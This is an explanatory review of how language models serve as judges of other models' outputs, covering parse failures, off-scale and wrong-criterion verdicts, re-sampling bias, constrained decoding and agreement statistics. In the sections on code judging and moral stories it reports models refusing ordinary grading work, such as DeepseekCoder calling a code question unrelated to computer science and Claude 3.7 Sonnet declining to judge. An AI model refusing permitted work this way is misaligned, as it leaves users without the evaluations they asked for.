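# Open language models as judges: why they fail to follow evaluation instructions, and what fine-tuned evaluators give up for reliability

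## Background: what a judge model is asked to do

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written prompt. Researchers now routinely use one language model, called a judge, to grade the output of others. The judge receives a criterion, or a longer written standard called a rubric, and applies it to that output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines judges in much the same way and notes that their main attraction is being cheaper and faster than human graders.

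A simple program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but many requests have no single right answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that includes a request for an engaging travel post about Hawaii. Older automatic measures score a text by the words it shares with a reference text, and a good travel post may share very few. People can grade such posts, but Zheng and colleagues paid their graders, mostly graduate students, $20 for every 20 questions. Judge models remove most of that cost, but their use has grown faster than efforts to check them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research which found that fewer than 8% of the studies using a judge model explicitly validated it against human judgment.

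### Why researchers wanted open judges

Most early judges were proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Cost was one reason to want an open judge. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) puts the price of a single large comparison with GPT-4 at over $2,000. Privacy was another reason, because users of a proprietary judge have to send every text they want graded to someone else's computers. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) raises this concern.

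The owner of a service can also replace the model behind it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime or composite, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

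A change of this kind alters a judge's grades. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two versions have different names, so a careful user would at least know that the model had changed. But midway through the study, the provider ended access to one of the older models. Nobody can withdraw or quietly alter weights that a researcher has already downloaded, although Sunkavalli warns that differences in the software running them might still shift scores.

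### One grading prompt, taken apart

Here is an invented prompt, short enough to examine whole:

> Someone asked: "Why is the sky blue?" A model answered: "Rayleigh scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength." Judge how easily a ten-year-old could understand this answer. Use a whole number from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Write one sentence of explanation, then a last line consisting of "Score:" and the number.

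The question about the sky is the task, and the sentence about Rayleigh scattering is the response. The criterion is ease of understanding for a ten-year-old. The rating scale is the set of permitted scores, here the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The last sentence specifies the output form so that a program can find the score. The criterion, scale and output form make up the evaluation instruction, the part of the prompt that specifies how to evaluate the response.

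Real prompts differ mainly in length. The default scoring prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists six qualities to consider, including accuracy and creativity, and requires a short explanation followed by a number from 1 to 10 in double square brackets. Three years later, the template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the same structure, with reasoning first and then a line with a score from 1 to 10. A rubric often also describes what earns each score. Some prompts include a reference answer, which helps when the judge might get the task wrong itself. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it the two responses to each question in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

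Scoring one response on a scale is called direct assessment. Adding a second response, such as "Sunlight is a mix of colours, and air bounces the blue part around the sky the most," turns the same prompt into a pairwise ranking. The criterion stays the same, but instead of giving a number, the judge must answer "A" if a ten-year-old would find the first response easier to understand, "B" if the second would be easier, or "tie".

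Ranking ten models by comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons per question, while direct assessment takes ten scores. But scores can miss a small difference between two good responses, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to change more than rankings if the judge model changes. Pairwise judges are biased by the order of the responses, favoring either the first or the second. When GPT-4 judged two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. The usual precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same response wins both times.

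### Four ways to disobey it

Suppose the judge replies to the sky prompt with "A child would struggle with this" and stops. A person would understand the reply, but a program looking for a line that starts with "Score:" would find nothing, and with thousands of answers to grade, nobody is reading each reply. This is a parse failure, an output from which a program cannot extract a verdict. Current models seldom produce one in ordinary conditions. In Sunkavalli's study, every judge, including the open Llama and Qwen models, returned a readable score for every essay. Parse failures can still occur in less ordinary conditions. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes a large Qwen3 model that had almost no parse failures in most settings but a high rate when it had to reason step by step in Greek.

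A verdict may also be readable but off the scale, such as "Score: 7" or "Score: 3.5". On the Brazilian exam, each skill is marked from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, so 100 is not a valid mark, yet judges returned marks like it. Sunkavalli changed each one to the nearest valid mark, rounding midpoints down, and kept the originals. This leaves the data usable, but it involves guessing which valid mark the judge would have given.

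A judge may also score the wrong criterion. For example, it writes "Score: 5" for the sentence about Rayleigh scattering because the physics is right, although the prompt asked whether a ten-year-old would understand it. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested for this by altering texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and found that models did confuse criteria. When a prompt contains several criteria, judges tend to give them all similar scores, according to *Curse of Knowledge* (2025). The score can also contradict the judge's own explanation. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) examined computer-science exams graded under an instruction to be strict and a rubric that allowed partial credit. In two runs that people checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zero scores came with a rationale listing points the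 student had earned.

Finally, the judge may do the task instead of judging the response. Asked to grade an explanation of why the sky is blue, it may write its own explanation or improve the given one without grading it. Usually the output contains no score, so the mistake shows up as a parse failure. But if the task were "How many moons does Mars have?" and the judge answered "2", a program that accepts any number in the output would record that as a score on a scale from 1 to 5. The evidence for this failure is indirect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that judges may misdescribe the response or "alter the task definition itself". *Judging the Judges* (2024) tested judges on dummy answers consisting only of the word "Yes" or "Sure", and some judges, notably the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, marked many of them correct. One explanation the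 paper offers is that the judge was grading the reference answer in its prompt instead of the response, but the experiment could not confirm this.

A program can detect a missing or off-scale verdict by looking for a number and checking that the scale permits it. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning ability, the software rejects malformed verdicts and runs the judge again. This check matters more than usual there because the judge lists only the items a response failed, so a list cut short would turn the remaining failures into passes. A program cannot detect a verdict on the wrong criterion or an answer that happens to look like a score in the same way, because "Score: 5" is the same string whatever produced it. Researchers have to expose these failures by experiment, damaging one quality of a text or planting a worthless answer and checking whether the score changes. For the same reason,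 *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) separately records whether a verdict could be parsed and whether it was right.

### Instruction tuning and fine-tuning

The first stage of training yields a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the sky prompt, it might well continue with another question and answer. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable replies, across many kinds of task, until it tends to do what a prompt requests. Zheng and colleagues made the open chatbot Vicuna-13B by training LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on about 125,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Their longest training run took around two days on eight processors. On MT-bench, with GPT-4 scoring out of 10, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and Vicuna-13B averaged 6.39. A prompted judge is a general-purpose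 model that receives its judging role from the prompt alone. It relies only on this general training to follow a grading prompt, as it would for any other instruction.

Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning uses a very broad set, while a fine-tuned evaluator is trained on a narrow set of judgments. As Huang and colleagues describe the process, developers first collect tasks, responses and verdicts, which may come from people or from GPT-4. They then choose a prompt template, such as one for scoring a single response from 1 to 5. During training, the model receives each filled-in template, and the procedure adjusts its weights slightly to make the recorded verdict, sometimes preceded by an explanation, a more probable output. After thousands of these adjustments, the model tends to produce verdicts of that kind for new responses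 too.

### How researchers test a judge

The standard test of a judge model compares its verdicts with human ones. For pairwise rankings and right-or-wrong verdicts, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge matches the human label. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people on MT-bench answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, and two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties and inconsistent verdicts are counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. GPT-4 is well known for having matched human graders in this study, but those graders disagreed with each other quite often.

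A judge's measured accuracy depends on the quality of the labels it is scored against. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten current models, including the open gpt-oss 120b, on 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the label for 553 of the 600 items was the majority verdict of the same judges. This somewhat inflates the figure, a weakness they acknowledge. Developers of open evaluators have often used GPT-4's verdicts as the standard instead of human ones. They have also relied heavily on in-domain tests, which are built the same way as the evaluator's training data.

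For scores on a scale, exact matches are a harsh standard, since a 4 is a better guess at a 5 than a 1 is. Many studies therefore report the Pearson correlation, written *r*. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. With *x* for the human scores, *y* for the judge's, and a bar for an average:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

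Take five responses, one human grader and two imaginary judges.

| Response | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The human average is 3, and the human scores differ from it by −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. Judge A's average is 4, and its scores differ from that average by the same amounts. The numerator is therefore 4, the denominator is √(4 × 4), and *r* is a perfect 1, although Judge A never gave the same score as the human. Judge B matched the human on three of the five responses, but its correlation is 2/√(4 × 2), or about 0.71. Adding a constant to every score moves the average by the same amount and leaves the differences unchanged, so the correlation stays the same.

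Correlation can miss large differences between judges in practice. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had correlations with the human essay scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. These differences may do little harm if the scores are used only to rank essays, but they do a great deal with a pass mark of 600. Under Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher judges, 56% of all the essays failed despite passing by the human score. Other agreement statistics reflect such shifts to varying degrees.

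### Two claims about open judges

Research on open judges in 2023 and 2024 produced two claims: that open models judge badly without training for the job, because they return verdicts that programs can't read or that neglect the criterion, and that the training that makes them reliable also makes them less flexible. A flexible judge has high steerability, meaning that its behaviour changes as intended when the evaluation instruction changes. For example, if the sky prompt is rewritten to use a scale from 1 to 10, the judge should give sensible scores on that scale. Both claims are based on models with 7 to 180 billion parameters, which newer models have since overtaken.

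## Untrained open models whose verdicts could not be read

In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) compared their fine-tuned evaluators with prompted judges. The open prompted judges were the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The researchers report that models not trained on judgments often missed the required format, which made it "extremely difficult to parse scoring decisions". They therefore reran each prompt until a program could read a score, a procedure they call impractical for regular use.

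The loop gave every model a full set of scores, so the models could be compared on judgment alone, but it also removed the failures from the results. The correlations for Llama 2 would look much the same whether it needed two attempts per score or twenty, and the word "often" doesn't specify how many it needed.

### What re-sampling costs and hides

If each call to the judge independently has probability *r* of yielding a readable verdict, the first readable verdict arrives on call number *k* with probability (1 − r)^(k − 1) × r, because all the calls before it must fail. The expected number of calls is therefore 1/r. A judge that is readable half the time needs two calls per readable verdict on average, and one that is readable 5% of the time needs 20. The four direct-assessment tests that Kim and colleagues used contain 3,640 judgments, so getting a readable verdict for each would take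 about 73,000 calls at the 5% rate.

A judge's average readability understates the expected number of calls when readability varies between prompts. If *r* is 0.9 for half the prompts and 0.1 for the rest, the average of 0.5 implies 2 calls per verdict, but the expected number is (1/0.9 + 1/0.1)/2, or about 5.6. The loop never ends on a prompt that the judge never answers readably. It also never ends after any failure at temperature zero, because the model always picks the most probable continuation and so repeats the same answer.

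Cost is the smaller problem, since re-sampling can also change the scores. Imagine a judge that leans equally towards a 2 and a 4 for some response. It states its 4s plainly, and a program can read 90% of them. It wraps its 2s in apologies and qualifications, and the program can read only 40%. In 100 calls the judge produces 50 verdicts of each kind, of which the program reads 20 of the 2s and 45 of the 4s. The average of those 65 scores is 220/65, or about 3.4, although the judge's own leaning averages 3. Stopping at the first readable verdict gives the same average over many such responses. If *p(s)* is the probability that the judge favours score *s*, and *r(s)* is the probability that a verdict of *s* is readable, then:

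recorded share of *s* = p(s) × r(s) / Σ p(t) × r(t), summed over every score *t* on the scale

The recorded share equals *p(s)* for every score only if the judge's outputs are equally likely to be readable whatever score they give. A researcher who keeps only the readable outputs cannot check this.

Dropping unreadable outputs instead of retrying can distort an average over a whole dataset just as badly. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity tests and found that one test's scoring program left unreadable answers out of the total. On a task of matching software vulnerabilities to their underlying weakness types, the open model Gemma-4 scored 100% under that rule, but 0.2% when every question was counted. Gemma-4 was answering questions rather than judging answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge's verdicts.

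### Failure rates on a test of judging code

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) published failure rates. Their test, CodeJudge-Eval, contains 1,860 programs written by language models for 457 programming problems. The judge reads a problem and a program, then picks from a lettered list what would happen if the program ran on a set of hidden test cases. The easiest version has three options: the program passes everything, it contains a syntax error, or it fails in some other way. Harder versions divide the failures into more types, for a total of six or nine options. The prompt states that the answer must be a single letter, repeats this at the end, and closes with the words "The answer is". The models ran at temperature zero, and a script searched each output for a letter using several patterns.

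The table shows the percentage of outputs in which the program found no letter. The first number in each cell is for the plain prompt, and the second is for a prompt that also contained one worked example.

| Judge | 3 options | 6 options | 9 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 44.4 / 37.8 | 58.7 / 40.7 | 60.2 / 36.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.1 / 11.3 | 37.4 / 8.7 | 48.2 / 12.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.2 / 1.3 | 2.0 / 0 | 0.7 / 0 |
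| DeepseekCoder 6.7B | 0.2 / 2.2 | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.8 / 8.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 2.4 / 0.3 | 2.5 / 0.4 | 1.5 / 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (proprietary) | 1.0 / 0 | 3.9 / 0 | 3.9 / 0 |
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 |

The table above omits CodeLlama because its published row repeats all six of Mistral-Nemo's numbers, which looks like a copying error. The text accompanying the published figures names Llama-3.1 and DeepseekCoder as the models that failed most, but the figures suggest they were Llama-3.1 and CodeGemma.

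Two of the small open models failed very often, but several others of about the same size produced readable verdicts at least as reliably as Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the results don't show that open models in general could not do so. With more options, Llama-3.1 failed much more often and Qwen2 failed less. Adding one worked example cut Llama-3.1's failure rate from 48% to 12% with nine options but raised it slightly with three. It also raised DeepseekCoder's failure rate in all three versions, and CodeGemma still failed more than a third of the time with an example.

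Zhao and colleagues give an example of each of three common kinds of failure. DeepseekCoder refused to answer on the ground that the question was "not related to computer science", although it was. Llama-3.1 started writing its own program instead of judging the one it was given. CodeGemma did judge the program, but in loose prose, calling the code "not well-written" with "a number of issues". A person could take that to mean that the program fails, but could not tell which of the nine letters it stands for.

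### Proprietary models fail too

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a leading proprietary model as well as in open ones. This study of moral judgment gave 21 models short stories in which one person either helps another or declines to. Each model had to give its opinion of the first person in one word, "good" or "bad". The 43,200 prompts covered every combination of names, wording, situation and the other person's reputation. Three models gave unreadable answers at a high rate: Anthropic's proprietary Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open models Llama 2 13B and Phi-4. Another open model, Gemma 2 27B, did so in some groups of prompts. The paper does not list the large open models DeepSeek V3 and R1 among those with the problem.

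The program that read the replies looked only at the first paragraph. It accepted a paragraph that contained either "good" or "bad" but not both, and it scored "neutral" as halfway between them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures were refusals. In one, it wrote that it could not judge "good" or "bad" on such limited information. Phi-4 also tended to avoid a verdict, listing ethical considerations instead. Llama 2 13B gave verdicts but surrounded them with explanation. One reply called its opinion of a man named Wei "bad" and then discussed the qualities of a good person, so the program rejected it for containing both words. In one failed answer, Gemma 2 27B first wrote "and nothing else", as though finishing the instruction, and put "bad" on the next line, outside the paragraph that the program read.

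A person could easily find the verdict in the replies about Wei and in those from Gemma. A parse failure depends on the program that reads the reply as well as on the judge, and a more tolerant program can record the wrong verdict. Under the rule that Pires and colleagues used, a reply that called someone "not a good person" without using the word "bad" would count as a verdict of "good".

The refusals also show that readability can depend on the content of the case, as it did for the imaginary judge whose 2s were hard to read. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 mostly refused when the person had declined to help, or when the story did not spell out the costs and benefits of helping. Pires and colleagues averaged the readable answers separately for helping and for declining, so the refusals could not change the relative weight of the two. But within the average for declining, stories with explicit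 costs and benefits would have counted for more than their share.

### Which causes have been tested

The best-tested causes are in the testers' own software. Berriche and colleagues changed one setting at a time and measured the difference. One test they audited stopped each model's output at the first line break. The open model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so it was cut off before it answered and scored zero. Letting it finish raised its average score to 85.9%. Another test limited answers to five tokens (words or parts of words). The service behind GPT-5.4 rejects limits that low, so all 2,189 requests failed. A third model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% under one rule for reading its stored outputs and 80.0% under another. These models were taking tests rather than judging, but the same kind of software handles a judge's verdict.

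Adding an explanation to the verdict is a well-documented failure. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, asked 14 models for one-word or one-letter answers and traced most unreadable outputs to violations such as adding an explanation anyway. There is also some experimental evidence that asking for reasoning can cause failures. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, the open model LongCat Flash Chat had consistently high failure rates in all five languages when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. It is less clear why models explain when told not to. Instruction tuning rewards full, helpful replies, which would make a bare "4" unusual, but none of these studies tested whether this is the cause.

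Because Pires and colleagues varied the stories systematically, they could establish that certain content triggers refusals. They attribute the refusals to ethical guidelines built into the models, but they infer this from the wording of the replies.

Two other explanations remain conjectures. One is that instruction-tuning data contains few examples of a grading prompt followed by a grade. The remark by Kim and colleagues about models without training on judgments fits this idea. So does the performance of M-Prometheus-14B, a fine-tuned evaluator that returned a readable verdict every time in both of the judging tasks that Sieker and Zarrieß describe as German. But the GPT models they tested did equally well without being sold as specialist judges, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many judgments their training included. A proper test would require training two copies of the same model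 on data that differed only in the number of judging examples.

The other conjecture is that a grading prompt confuses the model because it contains a second instruction. A judge of code has to treat "write a program that does this" as material to consider, even though it looks exactly like the requests the model was trained to follow. Llama-3.1 wrote a program, which fits this conjecture, but Zhao and colleagues did not try removing the inner request. They suggest more generally that the open models were worse at understanding the prompt, reasoning that the prompt and the program that read the verdicts must be sound because proprietary models rarely failed. This shows that a capable model could follow the prompt, but not what the weaker ones misunderstood. The large effect of a single example on Llama-3.1 suggests that part of its difficulty was the expected form of the answer.

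### Making an unreadable verdict impossible

A user who controls the software that runs a model can prevent most parse failures without training the model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next one.

Constrained decoding acts just before the software picks each token. The user supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted outputs. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema and masks all the others by setting their probabilities to zero. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, picks a token from them, and repeats until the output is complete. If the schema permits a whole number from 1 to 10, the output has to end after a "7", but after a "1" it can either end or continue with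 a "0".

In this example, a schema allows only a digit from 1 to 5 as the answer to the earlier question of whether a ten-year-old could understand a sentence about Rayleigh scattering. The probabilities are invented.

| First token | Probability before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "A" (as in "A child would struggle with this") | 55% | 0 |
| "I" | 25% | 0 |
| "The" | 12% | 0 |
| "4" | 4% | 50% |
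| "2" | 3% | 37.5% |
| "3" | 1% | 12.5% |

Masking guarantees a readable verdict, but the most likely score is a 4, even though the judge was about to write that a child would struggle. Before masking, the permitted digits together had a probability of 8%, so re-sampling until a reply opened with one of them would have taken an average of 12.5 calls. Constrained decoding takes one call and produces the same distorted mix of scores.

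A better schema requires an explanation and then a score, so the judge can write freely about the child's difficulties before the mask forces it to choose a number. The score may still contradict the explanation, and the judge may repeat itself until it reaches the length limit, leaving the output incomplete. Forcing a choice also turns a refusal into a verdict. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been allowed only "good" or "bad", the data would not have recorded its answer that the story gave too little information. Adding "cannot tell" to the schema would preserve such answers.

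CodeJudge-Eval shows that a model can return readable verdicts that are mostly wrong. With no example in the prompt, CodeQwen1.5 always returned a letter, but with three options it was right in 15% of cases, while random choice scored 34%. DeepseekCoder also returned a letter almost every time and was right in 10.4% of cases, close to the 9.6% that a judge would score by declaring every program correct.

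Constrained decoding nevertheless weakens one of the original reasons for fine-tuning evaluators. If an open judge's only problem is that programs cannot read its verdicts, a schema mostly solves it, and changing the scale from 1-5 to 1-10 means editing one line of the schema. Users of proprietary models can constrain decoding this way only if the owner's service supports it.

### Parse rates in 2026

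By 2026 most judges returned readable verdicts under most conditions, as the open Llama and Qwen models did on the Brazilian essays in Sunkavalli's study. The exceptions were severe and hard to predict from a model's size or origin.

In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, eight judges graded code comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. They had to identify errors from a list of 26 types and return them in JSON. The researchers tried four prompt styles and translated everything, including the JSON field names, into the language of the comments. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b failed on more than 20% of prompts, although the paper's discussion puts malformed JSON at around 15%. Most judges failed far less often. Failures tended to be slightly more common outside English, and within one language the failure rate could differ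 by 15 percentage points between prompts.

The same study found that when Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, had to reason step by step, more than 60% of its outputs in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch were valid JSON with empty fields. A simple parser would miss this failure, as would a schema that only required the fields to exist. The problem went away with other prompt styles.

Sieker and Zarrieß found even wider differences with a much simpler form of verdict. Each judge read a set of statements and a conclusion, and had to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. None of Qwen3-8B's answers were readable, and only 5% of those from the proprietary Claude Sonnet 4.5 were. The share was 85% for Qwen3-14B, a little over 92% for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and at least 98.9% for the other nine models. (Two column headings in the published table seem to be swapped, so these figures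 follow the paper's text, which agrees with its accuracy results.) When the judges instead assessed whether a reply had accepted a false assumption, 98.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were readable.

Qwen3-8B's result may be zero because the model writes out its reasoning first and reached a length limit meant for one-word answers, much as a line break cut off Qwen3.6's output. Sieker and Zarrieß did not test this explanation, and the model's success on the other task is evidence against it unless the two tasks had different length limits.

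How often a model's verdicts can be read depends heavily on the task. Phi-4 had one of the highest rates of unreadable verdicts when Pires and colleagues asked for moral judgments, but all its verdicts were readable when Sieker and Zarrieß asked about logic. Llama-3.1 8B gave unreadable verdicts on almost half of the nine-option code judgments and about 7% of the logical ones. Larger models are not always more readable. Qwen3-14B was far more readable than Qwen3-8B, but Gemma 2 27B produced more unreadable verdicts on the moral stories than the 9-billion-parameter version did. A parse rate measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and anyone setting up a judge has to measure it again with the actual prompt and parser. This takes little effort because counting unreadable outputs requires no human labels.

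Berriche and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a proprietary model rather than an open one, grade 486,620 test answers and return its verdicts in JSON. The output was valid in 100.00% of cases for multiple-choice questions and 99.99% for open-ended ones. GPT-5.4 also handled untidy answers well. People agreed with every verdict in a random sample of 80. In a sample of 120 chosen to be difficult, it made seven mistakes, sometimes crediting an answer that the model being tested had mentioned without settling on it.

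The logic task shows even more clearly that readable verdicts can be wrong. M-Prometheus-14B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all gave readable verdicts on every item, but only GPT-5 was right every time. M-Prometheus-14B was right 43% of the time and GPT-4.1 41%, both below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

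## Judges that answer in the right form but neglect the criteria

A judge can reply "A" or "B" every time, as its prompt requires, and still choose on the wrong grounds. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test designed to detect this. The judge has to choose between two answers to each of 419 requests. Only one answer follows the request, but the other often looks better.

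### Pairs in which the worse answer looks better

One request is for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The first answer is just "96", which is correct. The second explains how to work out the surface area of any cube and ends with the formula 6s², but never substitutes 4 for s. A judge that checks each answer against the request will choose "96", while one that rewards full, helpful-looking replies will choose the explanation.

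Zeng and colleagues took the longer answer from a similar request about calculating the surface area of any cube. They built 134 pairs this way and another 185 by other methods, such as having GPT-4 write answers that only seemed helpful. These 319 pairs form the adversarial set. To keep it difficult, they discarded any pair that ChatGPT judged correctly in most of eight attempts. The other 100 pairs, the natural set, came from existing collections of human preferences, edited so that one answer was clearly better. Researchers who had not seen the intended verdicts labelled 80 of the pairs, two to each pair, and agreed on 94%.

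The simplest prompt required the judge to reply with only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". On the natural set, GPT-4 was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for Llama 2 70B and 76.0% for Falcon 180B, both open models. On the adversarial set, GPT-4 scored 73.1%, Falcon 47.6% and Llama 2 32.6%, which is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Falcon's lead over Llama 2 is misleading. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the accuracy is an average over the two, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%. If *a* is the share of pairs on which the verdict survives the swap, then:

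share right in both orders = accuracy − (1 − a)/2

This holds because every pair with a changed verdict contributes one right answer and one wrong one. For the 134 pairs built like the cube example, the published percentages imply these counts:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Changed with the order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (proprietary) | 79 | 14 | 41 |
| PaLM 2 (proprietary) | 49 | 39 | 46 |
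| Falcon 180B | 20 | 79 | 35 |
| Llama 2 70B | 17 | 17 | 100 |
| ChatGPT (proprietary) | 6 | 36 | 92 |

Falcon was right in both orders almost as rarely as Llama 2, and most of its verdicts depended on which answer came first. Llama 2 consistently picked the wrong answer, whichever came first. ChatGPT did worst, partly because the researchers had filtered out the pairs it judged well. This filtering may also have lowered the scores of any judge that makes similar mistakes, so the adversarial scores don't show how often Llama 2 would fail in ordinary use. The natural set, where Llama 2 trailed GPT-4 by 16.5 points, is a better guide.

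It is also debatable whether these judges disobeyed anything, because in the simplest prompt Zeng and colleagues asked which answer was better for the request without saying that doing what the request asks matters more than style. They therefore added rules telling the judge to put faithful execution of the request ahead of qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail. On the adversarial set, this raised GPT-4's score from 73.1% to 80.8% and Llama 2's from 32.6% to 37.1%. Llama 2 still chose the wrong answer most of the time, despite the explicit instruction. When the judge also had to write its own checking questions and a reference answer first, Llama 2 reached 43.4% and GPT-4 82.8%. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before the verdict lowered its score to 76.6%. The researchers noticed that these explanations often leaned further towards the more polished answer.

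Asking for scores instead of a choice led to a different problem, frequent ties. When ChatGPT scored each answer separately from 0 to 9, it gave both answers in a pair the same score between 41% and 54% of the time, depending on the type of pair. With the added rules, it tied 62% of the time for one type. GPT-4 tied about 21% of its pairs, and if a tie counts as half right, its overall accuracy was the same as when it chose directly. Both models are proprietary, and Zeng and colleagues did not report this test for Llama 2 or Falcon.

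### The same answers under the opposite request

A smaller experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives more direct evidence of neglect. They took requests that each had one helpful and one unhelpful answer, and added a prefix asking for an unhelpful answer. The answers stayed the same, but the unhelpful one was now the correct choice.

With the original requests, Llama 2 70B was right 99.2% of the time and Falcon 97.5%. With the prefix, their accuracy fell to 5.9% and 9.3%, while GPT-4's fell from 100% to 97.5%. The two open models could tell which answer was helpful, but they kept choosing it after the request had changed.

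The test is somewhat artificial. Few people ask for unhelpful answers, developers train chat models to be helpful, and the researchers again kept only pairs that were difficult for ChatGPT. The prefix also changed the task rather than the evaluation instruction. But a judge must consider the whole request to assess whether an answer fits it.

### How much a detailed rubric helps

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) had judges score texts from 1 to 5 under three different evaluation prompts. The first asked only about the quality of the response. The second added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality". The third also defined the criterion and described each score, with a 1 for a story "full of absurd things" and a 5 for one that fully agreed with common sense.

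The texts included news summaries, conversations, stories and solutions to reasoning problems. They came from eight datasets in which people had scored the texts, on 34 criteria in all. Each judge produced 20 scores per text, and the table shows the Pearson correlation between the average of those scores and the human score. The last column gives a measure that uses no grading prompt.

| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric | Perplexity |
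|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (proprietary) | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (proprietary) | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo a little, but the full rubric added almost nothing. Phi-3 did worse with the rubric than with the name alone. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions bring little benefit. That is fair for the larger models, but the two smallest gained more, and Llama 3 8B with a full rubric nearly matched Llama 3 70B.

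The type of text also mattered. On one set of creative stories, the average correlation rose from 0.19 with the vaguest prompt to 0.34 with the full rubric, but on news summaries it rose only from 0.35 to 0.38. A rubric seems to help most when the criterion is so unusual that its name doesn't make its meaning clear.

A judge may gain little from a definition of a criterion such as "fluency" because it already applies the term as people do, or because it ignores the criterion and scores every text for general quality. The perplexity column was meant to help distinguish these cases.

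### Perplexity as a rival to the prompt

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the task and then the response, and at each step it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a response of *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

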